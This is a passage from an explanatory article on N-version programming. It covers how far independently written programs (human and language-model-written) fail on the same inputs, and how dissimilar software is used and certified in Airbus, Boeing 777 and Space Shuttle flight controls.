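| 0.01 to 0.1 | 19-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
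| 0.001 to 0.01 | 68-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 135-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold |

A second program improves reliability more when the individual programs are already reliable, but the gain grows much more slowly than it would if the programs failed independently, and on average it levels off at around 100-fold.

One group of programs for the step-counting problem shows why. The correct count for the number 1 is 1, but 81 people submitted a first program that gave 4. These programs failed on only three of the 2,500 test inputs. Another 5,518 first submissions passed every test. In a pool of only these two groups, 1.4 percent of programs are faulty and each faulty program fails on 0.12 percent of inputs, so the average pfd is about 0.000017. If failures were independent, a second program would make the system nearly 60,000 times more reliable. But all 81 faulty programs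 fail on the same three inputs, so a pair fails on those inputs whenever both programs are faulty. The gain is therefore 5,599/81, or about 69-fold.

The rarity of the three inputs cancels out of that calculation. A rarely triggered mistake makes every program that contains it look reliable, but it limits the gain just as much as a frequently triggered one. The limit depends on the share of programmers who make the mistake, and it is the same limit that the shared fraction sets in Bishop's model.

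The gain varied widely between problems, especially when the programs were reliable. On a problem called "Just the facts," it shrank as the pool became more reliable, because the most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on input 9375. The 54-fold gain in Knight and Leveson's data, where the average pfd was 0.0007, is below the contest average for that pfd range but within the spread.

Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution and Its Application in Safety*, object that the contest programs are too simple, and the versions far too numerous, to represent realistic practice. Van der Meulen and Revilla accept much of this, and compare their programs to a single unchecked module. The contest data are good evidence that the gain levels off, since the pattern appeared across many problems, but weak evidence that it would level off at 100-fold in a flight control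 program.

### Three average versions or one good one?

Even a 19-fold gain in reliability might justify the cost of extra versions. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several average versions are better than one good version. He had earlier compared nine commercial packages for processing seismic data and found that software errors made their results differ in the first or second decimal place. Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, describe his argument as tentative and note that it starts from the reliability gain in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Hatton accepted that versions do not fail independently, but concluded that the N-version approach was still significantly superior and that its advantage would probably grow.

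The value of extra versions depends on how much voting reduces failures compared with spending the same money on a single program. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students spent about 48 hours on each version. A group of three versions took about 95 hours more than one version and failed 19 times less often. To complete the comparison, somebody would have to give one programmer the extra 95 hours for testing and review, and measure whether the program improved as much.

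Knight and Leveson wrote around 1990 that only one university experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, had tried to find out whether sophisticated testing or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) would have been a better use of the money than N-version programming. They said N-version programming would not be their first choice for making software more reliable. Popov and Strigini report that supporters of diversity call the case for a better single version unproven. They add that such arguments cannot be settled rationally until people agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity in a given situation.

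Bishop compares one version with three by the chance of getting fault-free programs. If each version has a probability q of containing no faults, the chance that at least two of three are fault-free is q²(3 − 2q). When q is 0.5, three versions are no better than one. When q is 0.9, the chance that fewer than two of the three are fault-free is 2.8 percent, compared with a 10 percent chance that a single version is faulty. When q is 0.99, the figures are 0.03 percent and 1 percent.

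This calculation underestimates the benefit of voting in one respect, because two faulty versions may fail on different inputs and be outvoted each time. It overestimates the benefit in another, because it assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, although an unclear specification makes all of them more likely to fail. It also ignores how the money saved by writing only one version could improve that version. In the second example, that money would have to raise the single team's chance of writing a fault-free program from 90 to about 97 percent to match the group of three. Bishop treats diversity as a supplement to careful quality control, since three versions offer the most protection when each is already unlikely to be faulty.

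Run-time checks, which flag implausible results as a program runs, are a cheaper alternative to a second version. Van der Meulen also measured these. They reduced undetected failures, but much less than a second program did and far less consistently, because whether a check catches the mistakes programmers actually make is largely luck. If the two cost the same, the contest data favor the second version. The data do not show how much a year of extra testing would help.

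### What the extra versions cost

Each extra version adds the cost of another team, and that cost continues after delivery because every change in the requirements means changing and retesting every version. Van der Meulen, writing about sensors that contain software, warns that more complex maintenance can make failures more likely.

Extra versions recover some of their cost by helping to find faults during testing. In the rerun of the Project on Diverse Software, comparing the versions' outputs revealed 31 of 33 distinct faults. On the launch interceptor programs, the same technique found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. In another experiment it found only 123 of 270, though no other method did better. Bishop thinks the two lower scores may partly reflect how the researchers counted. In those experiments, they counted a fault as found only if a majority of versions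 outvoted the faulty one, whereas in the rerun the researchers investigated every disagreement.

Every result in a voting system has to pass through the voter, which can also fail. The average group of three in Knight and Leveson's data fails on 37 cases in a million with a perfect voter. With a voter that fails once in 10,000 cases, the total rises to about 137 in a million, and the gain over a single version falls from 19-fold to about fivefold. A voter is usually much simpler than the programs whose outputs it compares, so engineers have a better chance of getting it right, but they have to build and check it to a higher standard than any of the versions.

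Buying existing products avoids most of the development cost. Van der Meulen describes studies by Ilir Gashi, who collected bug reports for four database servers, including Oracle and Microsoft SQL Server, and checked whether each bug also affected the other products. Very few bugs affected more than one server, and none caused failures in more than two. Bug reports do not show how often a bug causes failures in use, so these studies cannot provide a reliability gain to compare with the 54-fold figure.

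### When correct versions disagree

Voting can fail even when every version is correct. Suppose a controller must open a valve when the pressure exceeds 100 units. Because of rounding, one version calculates the pressure as 99.9999 and another as 100.0001. Both values are accurate enough, but the first version keeps the valve closed and the second opens it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem in 1989.

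A voter can allow for small differences between numbers, but the decision has turned a tiny difference into two opposite commands. Treating values within 0.001 of the limit as equal to it only moves the problem to 99.999 and 100.001, where two versions can again decide differently. With three versions and one yes-or-no decision, two versions will always agree, but after several such decisions all three may have taken different paths and produced different answers.

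The measured gains in reliability leave out failures that occur when correct versions give different answers. Knight and Leveson gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision, so that rounding differences would not make correct versions look faulty. Van der Meulen and Revilla excluded contest problems with more than one correct answer, reasoning that a pair whose answers differ has to count as a failed system even if both answers are right.

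The usual remedy is to have the versions vote on intermediate values before each important decision and continue with the agreed value. Related outputs need a single vote on the whole set. If two trains approach a junction, a controller can safely stop either one and let the other pass, but a system that votes on each signal separately could combine parts of two safe plans into an unsafe one.

This remedy pushes the versions toward the same design, as it did in the six-language study. That study also restored a failed version by giving it new internal values taken from the others, which requires every version to keep the same variables. The versions came to disagree because of extra variables that the specification did not mention, so Avizienis, Lyu and Schütz made a rule that programmers must not add any. Bishop is unsure how much such constraints reduce diversity, since most of the faults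 in the experiments lay inside individual modules and came from the specification or from gaps in the programmers' knowledge.

Some systems avoid most of the problem. When a reactor's readings are right at the limit, it is acceptable for the protection system either to shut down the reactor or not, and a disagreement between versions only causes a short delay until the readings change. Railway signaling works largely with on-or-off values, which need no rounding. In continuous control, feedback from the plant keeps the versions' results close together. Most of the industrial systems Bishop reviewed in 1995 were of these kinds.

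## Do programs written by language models fail more independently?

N-version programming has remained rare because writing and maintaining several versions is expensive. Language models can now write a short program from an ordinary description very cheaply, so a project could commission dozens of versions instead of two or three. The extra versions help only if they fail on different inputs, and they may not, because the models learned from much of the same public code. In 2026, three research groups found that the programs usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but the groups disagree about how much a second or third program still helps.

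### The launch interceptor experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it write files, run programs and correct its own mistakes. They used five agent systems running 23 models between them, and asked each model for three versions, one each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. Like the students, every agent received the original specification, sample inputs and a function for comparing numbers.

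Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance cases. Twelve never produced the required program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points out that the agents that failed got no chance to fix their code. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 accepted programs on a million random inputs and counted failures the same way Knight and Leveson had.

| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
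|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one version | 702 | 387 |
| Cases on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | 37 | 131 |
| Gain from voting | 19-fold | 3-fold |

The agents' failures overlapped far more than chance would explain, with a z-score of 29. (Ron and colleagues write that 24 of the 1986 versions failed at least once, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.) The average agent version failed about half as often as the average student version, but the average voting group of agent versions failed more than three times as often as the average student group. These rates are not strictly comparable, because Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from the whole input range, while Knight and Leveson's generator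 imitated real use.

The number of coincident cases doesn't show the reason, because it counts a case once whether two versions fail on it or 20 do. Twenty-one of the agents' versions failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs they form, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. That total is possible only if 16 versions shared one set of failures and another two shared a different set. The counts for each combination of languages are consistent with the 16 being four Pascal, four Python and eight Rust programs. These apparently all failed on the same 419 inputs, since Ron and colleagues found exactly 419 coincident cases within each language.

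The shared mistake was geometric. Three of the 15 launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and most of the faulty programs failed on two of these conditions. Many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ when the triangle is long and flat. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program that uses the circumcircle wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

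Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. Those weaknesses explain a smaller group of failures, in which versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the other side. The two measurements can give different answers when the program compares only the leading digits, which also caused the cosine fault of 1986. Weaknesses in the specification do not explain the circle fault well, because whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius has a definite answer. That fault looks more like the forgotten 180-degree angle in the student programs.

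Voting removed the mistakes that only one version made, but it did not remove the mistake that versions shared. The worst version failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. That version produced 56 percent of all the failures. The other 47 versions averaged 173 failures each, not far above the average of 131 for the voting groups. Much of the threefold gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program.

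Ron and colleagues emphasize that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But 10,296 of those groups could not have failed, because at least two of their three versions had no failures. Among the 7,000 groups with at least two faulty versions, which could avoid failure only if those versions failed on different inputs, 1,548, or 22 percent, never failed.

### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

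Results from one specification may not hold for others. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. They chose these from 1,651 by dropping problems with short solutions and those that earlier machine-written programs had nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Twelve models each wrote five programs per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41 percent of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

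They then compared programs in pairs. If two programs fail F1 and F2 of a problem's T tests, and their failures are unrelated, the number of tests that both fail should average:

expected shared failures = F1 × F2 / T

The pair's score is the difference between the observed and expected numbers of shared failures, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. If two programs each fail five of 20 tests, they would share 1.25 failures on average if they failed independently. If they share all five, the score is about 4.4. The method adjusts for each program's failure rate but treats all tests as equally hard. It therefore detects the dependence that Eckhardt and Lee attributed to varying difficulty, but can't separate it from dependence with other causes.

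On ordinary tests the average score was 2.04, and 66 percent of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39 and the share was 72 percent. Part of the increase in the average comes from the number of tests, because the highest possible score for T tests is √(T − 1). That limit is 3 for the ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the 21 or so edge cases in a typical problem. The averages are roughly 68 and 77 percent of those limits, so the edge cases were still worse, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

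To measure the benefit of voting, Nogueira and colleagues counted a program or group as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Single programs were correct 88 percent of the time, groups of three 90 percent and groups of five 91 percent. Groups of three achieved 43 percent of the gain that the same programs would have achieved if they had failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When one model wrote all the versions, these figures were only 27 and 24 percent. The 88 percent figure for single programs is hard to reconcile with their count of programs, which implies that about two-thirds of those they kept passed every test. The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable than the absolute levels.

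GPT-OSS, an openly available model from OpenAI, was correct 98 percent of the time alone, while the most reliable pairing of models, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, was correct 97 percent of the time. Pairing weak models improved reliability little, and one such pairing was less reliable than its members when five versions voted. In this study, using a clearly superior model alone would have been better than combining it with another, but a project facing a new problem might not know which model was superior.

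Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of them had the same fault. The task was to work out how values on a grid connect, but the programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions instead of the arrangement of the values. On another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they used a slow method, and four models had written 209 of them.

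Shared mistakes do the most harm when the wrong answer is the most common one. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen named this the "popularity trap" in 2025. Models with similar training produced the same plausible but wrong program, and voting discarded the correct minority. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, those demands had a difficulty above one half.

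### Pairing a human program with a machine one

If models tend to share mistakes, pairing a machine-written program with a human one might work better. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this on the three contest problems from van der Meulen and Revilla's language study. The human programs were contest submissions written before language models were common. Fourteen models produced 24,800 programs for each problem, in C, C++, Java and Pascal. The researchers excluded programs that failed every test and calculated how much more reliable a 1-out-of-2 pair was than a single program. As in the earlier study, they removed the least reliable programs step by step to see how the gain changed with quality.

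| Problem and average pfd of one program | Two human programs | Two machine programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step counting, 0.0001 | 168-fold | 3,344-fold | 6,342-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Dividing a factorial, 0.00001 | 212-fold | 119-fold | 407-fold | 100,000-fold |

Pairs with one human program and one machine program did best in almost every comparison. Neither all-human nor all-machine pairs had a consistent advantage over the other. On the remaining problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, two human programs gained 2,093-fold at a pfd of 0.00001, and two machine programs gained 1,206-fold.

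The mixed pairs did well because human and model programs tended to fail on different inputs. In the step-counting problem, each input is a pair of numbers that mark the ends of a range. On each of 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43 percent of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5 percent of the programs from commercial models. Exactly 3,725 inputs give the larger number first, so the human programmers whose code failed presumably assumed the smaller one would come first. Programs from openly available models failed on about the same number of inputs. The benefit of mixing therefore depended on which models the researchers chose, not just on pairing a human author with a machine.

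For step counting, some mixed pools did better than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller's covariance formula allows this when the demands that are hard for one source are easy for the other. Pairing human programs with programs from openly available models gave a gain of more than 2.9 million at a pfd of 0.00001, where independence would give 100,000. Almeida and colleagues call this figure mathematically correct but deceptive, and attribute nearly all of the pair's reliability to the human program. They also warn that when few faulty programs remain in a pool, a single type of fault can dominate and inflate the gain.

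A large gain can also arise without diversity, because the most reliable pools consist almost entirely of perfect programs. With 5,000 tests, an average pfd of 0.0000001 means that at least 99.95 percent of the programs never fail a test. Adding a second program from such a pool would reduce failures about 2,000-fold even if every faulty program failed on the same test. At that level, pairing the human step-counting programs reduced failures about 1,900-fold, roughly what complete overlap would produce. Pairing the machine programs reduced them about 11,500-fold, which suggests some variety among their few remaining faults.

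### Which kinds of variation helped

Nogueira and colleagues measured how much varying the model, language or prompt style contributes to the gain from voting. For each, the table gives the share of the possible gain that voting achieved when all the versions shared it and when they did not.

| What varied | Three versions: same | Three versions: mixed | Five versions: same | Five versions: mixed |
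|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered most. All 12 models gained more from being combined with other models than from extra versions of their own. Pairings also differed widely. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures overlapped least, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five.

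Prompt style made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Almeida and colleagues tested temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 made pairs of machine programs more diverse on two of the three problems, but nearly halved the number of usable programs on one of them. The higher temperature did not change the gain from pairing a machine program with a human one.

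The evidence on how much mixing programming languages helps is conflicting. In the launch interceptor experiment the circle fault appeared in all three languages, and Nogueira and colleagues found only a modest benefit from mixing them. Almeida and colleagues found a large benefit in some cases. For step counting, pairing machine-written C++ and Java programs with a pfd of 0.00005 lowered the pfd about 44,000-fold, more than twice what independence predicts, although at least three-quarters of the programs in those pools never failed. Mixing languages probably helps when the remaining faults are slips that a particular language encourages, and does little when the model has misunderstood the problem, which would agree with van der Meulen and Revilla's findings for human programmers.

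How different two programs look is a poor guide to whether they fail on different tests. In C++, programs from different models were less alike than programs from the same model (0.55 versus 0.76 on a scale of textual and structural similarity), but they still failed on many of the same tests.

### Asking a model to check or rewrite existing code

In the three studies above, each model worked from a description of the problem. Developers can also give a model an existing program and ask it to write a second program to check the first. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a case in which this failed almost completely.

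Rovai's project compared two public catalogs of objects in Earth orbit and counted how often they disagreed about whether an object was still in orbit. People had written two programs to calculate this count, using different languages and data structures. Both gave 932, but the correct figure was about 220. Both programs used the same list of status codes, which was based on a misreading of the catalog. For example, when a spacecraft's record ended because it had docked with another, both programs treated the spacecraft as still in orbit, even if it had landed later.

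Rovai then gave the faulty code to three Claude models and asked them 75 times for a second calculation. Some prompts asked for an "independent" one, and others prohibited sharing any code. Seventy-two of the 75 new programs returned the same wrong number, 932. When the prompt included the catalog's own definitions of the status codes, 29 of the 30 programs still returned 932. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the fault, by stopping when it met codes it had not classified.

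The experiment shows that asking a model for independence is not enough to undo the influence of code it has already seen. It does not show how often the models would have misread the catalog on their own, because, unlike N-version teams, they had seen the faulty program. The experiment covers one task and one family of models, with five attempts at each combination of model and prompt, and the models could not look anything up.

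The method in *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) depends on existing code by design. It is meant for replicated systems, in which several computers run the same protocol so that the service survives if a limited number of them fail. A single bug in the shared software can defeat this protection. Vogel and colleagues had several models rewrite the software function by function, and kept a new function only if it passed tests, was not a near-copy of the original and produced different machine code. They also tried giving the models only a description of each function, but the results did not fit the rest of the program.

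With this method, Vogel and colleagues could replace up to 65 percent of a system's code. In a small trial, the models also removed three known bugs without being told about them. But the researchers say they cannot show that the versions fail independently. Their checks measure differences in the code, and they assume a degree of independence when they estimate the security benefit.

### Small problems and older models

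All three studies used small, self-contained problems. Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems a best case for independence because they have precise specifications and one correct answer, whereas ambiguity in real projects could lead several versions to the same mistake. This is plausible, but nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on a large system. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique (2026) tested more realistic software by having agents rewrite ten Linux utilities and running the new programs on random inputs. They were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more hangs, such as endless loops. Because the kinds of failure differ, combining human-written and agent-written versions might be useful, but Shafique did not test whether they failed on the same inputs.

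The models' training data may also have included these problems. The launch interceptor specification dates from the 1980s, and the contest problems are widely discussed online. Almeida and colleagues accept that this could affect their results. Nogueira and colleagues doubt that memorized solutions explain the overlap they found, since the strongest models, which should have memorized the most, shared the fewest failures with other models.

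Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will not necessarily be independent. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available. Ron and colleagues' selection included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which Rovai used, have already overtaken it. Better models also make small problems less informative. None of the 11 admitted launch interceptor programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any of the million inputs, so they provide no evidence about whether their failures would coincide. Researchers will need harder problems to test that.

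## How do aircraft and spacecraft use dissimilar software?

Aviation engineers use the term "dissimilar software" for deliberately different versions of a program, and airlines have flown with it since the Airbus A310 entered service in 1983. In the experiments, researchers ran the programs by themselves, but airliner designers also have to decide what the aircraft should do when two programs disagree in flight.

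### Why detecting a disagreement is not enough

An aircraft's control system can fail by moving a surface when it should not, or by ceasing to work. On the A310, digital computers controlled only the slats, flaps and spoilers, which are movable panels on the wings. The pilot moved the main controls through rods and cables. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001) explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* that Airbus had to make uncommanded movement of these panels extremely improbable, but could accept losing the use of them because that only gave the crew more work. A pair of programs that disconnects when its outputs differ meets both requirements. Knight and Leveson write that the A310's two programs ran on separate microprocessors, each with its own timing. Their outputs would differ slightly even when both were correct, which is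 presumably why the system disconnected only after a large difference had lasted for a set time.

The A320, which entered service in 1988, is a fly-by-wire aircraft whose control surfaces all respond to electrical commands. If all its computers disconnected, the crew would have only a limited mechanical backup. Airbus therefore required that the system send no wrong commands and that its complete loss be extremely improbable. These aims conflict because stricter comparison of outputs makes wrong commands rarer but shutdowns more common, so the aircraft needs other computers that can take over when one shuts down.

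### Airbus: paired programs in two kinds of computer

Five computers control the A320's elevators, ailerons and spoilers, and the crew can fly the aircraft safely with only one of them working. Each computer is split into a command channel and a monitor channel, each with its own processor, memory, power supply and program.

The command half works out how far a control surface should move and sends the order. The monitor half calculates where the surface should be and compares this with its actual position. The two halves also compare certain variables with each other. If a difference exceeds a threshold for long enough, either half can open relays that cut the computer off from the rest of the aircraft. The next computer in a fixed order of priority then takes over almost instantly.

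If the command half orders the elevator to move eight degrees but the monitor half calculates that three is right, the computer shuts itself down without determining which half is wrong. The aircraft loses the working half along with the faulty one, but it can tolerate this because four other computers remain. Unlike the N-version systems in the experiments, the A320 does not take a majority vote.

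The threshold is hard to set because one that is too tight will shut down healthy computers over sensor inaccuracy and small timing differences, while one that is too wide can let a real error reach the control surface. Briere and colleagues describe engineers assessing how errors too small to detect would affect the aircraft's handling and structure. A monitor can also break without anyone noticing, because its failure has no effect until the command half fails too. The computers therefore test themselves whenever the aircraft powers up, at least once a day.

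This arrangement would give little protection against software mistakes if every computer ran the same program. The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the 68010 microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around the 80186. The two kinds of computer also have different internal designs and functional specifications. Each kind has separate programs for its command and monitor halves, so the aircraft carries four software packages, although one could do the job.

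Using different programs in the two halves makes it less likely that both will produce the same wrong command, and using two kinds of computer makes it less likely that one mistake will shut down all five.

Airbus used different specifications as well as different teams. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the SEC has fewer functions than the ELAC. For example, it lacks some of the flight envelope protections, which stop the pilot from taking the aircraft outside safe limits of speed, angle and load. The three regard the SEC's program as more robust because it is simpler. It may give passengers a less smooth ride, but it only needs to keep the aircraft flying. In Littlewood and Miller's model, the two kinds of computer have different difficulty functions partly because they face different demands.

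On the later A330 and A340, a tool wrote part of the primary computers' code automatically from graphical specification sheets. To preserve some dissimilarity, Airbus used different code translators for the command and monitor halves and had programmers write the secondary computers' code by hand. Using two translators protects against a mistake in either one, but if both work from the same sheet, both will reproduce any mistake in it. On the A340-600, which entered service in 2002, tools wrote a significant part of the code for both the primary and secondary computers.

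Traverse and colleagues also report that as the number of component suppliers fell, two design teams that chose their parts separately became more likely to choose some of the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree to use different components. Salako and Strigini's model supports the same rule for algorithms.

Airbus puts the computers in three places and routes the wiring for the command and monitor halves of each computer separately, because different programs do not protect against a burst engine or a cut cable. The A320 also has a mechanical backup that controls the rudder and the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail.

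### Boeing 777: one program on different processors

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains that all nine lanes calculate the same control laws, the rules that turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. In each computer, one lane transmits results while the other two check it, and two lanes can mark the third as faulty. The three computers then compare commands, and each sends out the middle value. If the computers calculate 4.9, 5.0 and 12 degrees, all three send 5.0.

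Four simpler, mainly analog units receive these commands and drive the actuators. If the primary flight computers fail, or the pilot switches them off, the pilot's controls send signals directly to these units. Cables to two spoiler panels and the stabilizer provide a further backup.

Bartley describes the nine lanes as identical, while Y. C. Yeh, another Boeing engineer, called them dissimilar in 1996. Both are partly right, because each computer's three lanes use different processors and compilers (a compiler translates source code into processor instructions) but run the same Ada source program. A flaw in one processor or compiler would affect one lane in each computer, and the other two would outvote it, but a mistake in the source program would affect all nine lanes.

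| Where the mistake is | Two halves of an Airbus computer | Two kinds of Airbus computer | Nine lanes of the 777 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A processor's design | Probably both | One kind | One lane in each computer |
| One team's program | One half | One kind | All nine |
| A requirement that every program follows | Both | Both | All nine |

Boeing had originally planned to use separately written programs. According to The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995), it assigned three teams at GEC-Avionics in London to write the code for the primary flight computers. The teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specification, which slowed the work, and Boeing eventually decided to have one team write a single program for all three computers. The newspaper attributes this to an unnamed source close to GEC-Avionics, and Boeing declined to be interviewed.

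The explanation is plausible, since the project was running late and the NASA teams in the 1980s had also needed many clarifications for a much smaller program. Boeing gave up protection against coding mistakes made by one team, but it could put the effort of three teams into one program. Nobody has published a comparison showing whether this made the final program better.

Separate teams would probably not have prevented one of the problems found in flight tests. The flight computers compared the rudder's reported position with the one they had commanded, and shut the rudder down if the two differed too much. On several early flights, the rudder appeared to move about two degrees too far, and the computers shut off all rudder control. A source on the program told The Seattle Times that the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex when the rudder moved. Three teams with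 the same information about the tail might well have chosen limits that were too narrow. Engineers fixed the problem by widening the acceptable range.

### The Space Shuttle's backup program

NASA's Space Shuttle carried five general-purpose computers of the same type. During launch and landing, four of them ran identical copies of the primary flight software, which IBM wrote. Comparing the four protected the crew against a hardware failure, but a mistake in the software could have disabled all four at once. The fifth computer therefore ran a smaller program that Rockwell wrote separately and that could take the Shuttle to orbit or bring it home.

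The backup followed the flight so that it would be ready to take over, but it did not vote with the other computers. The astronauts had to decide whether to hand control to it. This design avoided having a voter compare two programs that calculate things differently, but it relied on the crew to recognize a failure in time. No crew ever had to use the backup in flight.

The backup did delay the first launch, however. NASA called off the attempt on 10 April 1981 because the backup could not synchronize with the primary software. The backup followed the flight by reading the data passing between the primary computers and the rest of the vehicle, and it needed that data to arrive at particular times. A rare startup error in the primary computers had left part of their software out of step with the rest. Restarting them cleared the problem, and the Shuttle flew two days later.

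The fault was in the timing that the two programs had to agree on, and neither had miscalculated anything about the flight. With no backup, the primary software could have run without anyone noticing the fault. Adding a second program protects against some failures but creates a new connection that can fail. This failure happened on the ground, where waiting was safe.

### What regulators give credit for

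American and European aviation regulations, both numbered 25.1309, require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable," which engineers interpret as no more than about one per billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains this and related terms in Advisory Circular 25.1309. Another rule for flight controls prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe.

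Briere and colleagues explain that Airbus assesses physical failures, such as a broken circuit, with both engineering judgment and probability calculations, but assesses design mistakes, including those in software, with judgment alone. Testing cannot demonstrate a software failure rate as low as one per billion hours, so regulators instead require a strict development process. This process follows a guideline called DO-178, whose most demanding level applies to programs that could contribute to a catastrophe. An aircraft maker therefore does not multiply the failure probabilities of two programs to reach the required figure.

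The current edition, DO-178C, uses N-version programming, software diversity and dissimilar software as names for the same technique. NASA's (2022) training slides on common-cause software failures quote DO-178C's statement that such versions "may avoid some sources of common errors." The guideline also warns that any work finished before the versions diverge, such as a shared specification, remains a possible source of error.

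The previous edition, DO-178B, was more direct about how much credit dissimilarity deserves. According to the National Academies, it did not require software diversity, and a company that wanted to do less of the normal development work because it used diversity had to persuade the FAA. DO-178B stated that the degree of protection was "not usually measurable." It also warned that comparing dissimilar versions makes losing the function more likely, because the comparison can stop the system when it detects an actual error or when a brief disturbance exceeds the threshold.

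Traverse and colleagues found no clear requirement for a system to tolerate design mistakes, unless its maker wants to spend less effort assuring the development process. Airbus uses dissimilarity in addition to a strict process, and Briere and colleagues say it does not use dissimilarity to reduce work on software quality. This is the opposite of the early hope that several cheaper programs could replace one expensive program. Traverse (2004) states in a set of Airbus slides that the last-resort backup earns no certification credit either.

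The rules thus leave the decision about dissimilar software largely to the manufacturer. Regulators approved the Airbus system with separately written programs and the 777 with a single source program. This flexibility is reasonable given the experiments, since no one can calculate how much a particular pair of programs will gain from being dissimilar. However, certification therefore does not show how effective the dissimilarity is.

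### What the service record shows

According to Traverse and colleagues, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006, with a record the company considered satisfactory. They report two cases in which having two kinds of computer helped. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature disabled both ELACs, because a batch of those computers contained a component that could not withstand the full specified temperature range. On an A340 flight, an unusual hardware failure in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers, and a reset restored them.

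Both cases support the decision to use two kinds of computer, since the same problem disabled every computer of one kind. They show that dissimilar equipment can prevent a total loss of control. But both began with hardware problems rather than programming mistakes, so they provide little evidence about how often separately written programs contain different mistakes.

Serious failures have also begun outside the flight control programs. On 1 August 2005, a 777 flying on autopilot from Australia to Malaysia suffered what Johnson and Holloway call a significant upset. Investigators found that a software anomaly had allowed the unit that measured the aircraft's movement through the air to use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The primary flight computers and autopilot then used the unit's results. Comparing the nine lanes could not reveal this mistake if they all received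 the same wrong data.

An accident three years later involved a mistake in a rule that the flight control computers followed. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing unbelted passengers against the ceiling. Rushby (2009) reports 12 serious injuries in lecture slides on the accident. A less severe nose-down movement followed. In an early statement reproduced by Cousot (2009), the Australian investigators said that the aircraft lost at most 650 feet during the recovery and that the problem probably originated in one of its air data and inertial reference units. That unit was sending random spikes, or brief false readings.

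The aircraft had three sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, so one bad source should not have been able to cause a dive. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, published in 2011, explained how one did. When one reading suddenly jumped, the primary computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike correctly, but if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could treat it as valid. They then responded as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down to prevent a stall.

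The fault was therefore in the rule for handling the readings, so extra programs written to the same rule would not have helped. The simpler secondary computers might have behaved differently, since they have fewer flight envelope protections, but they take over only when the primary computers stop. A second program that checked the sensor data differently could have helped, if it had been able to block the command when its result differed.

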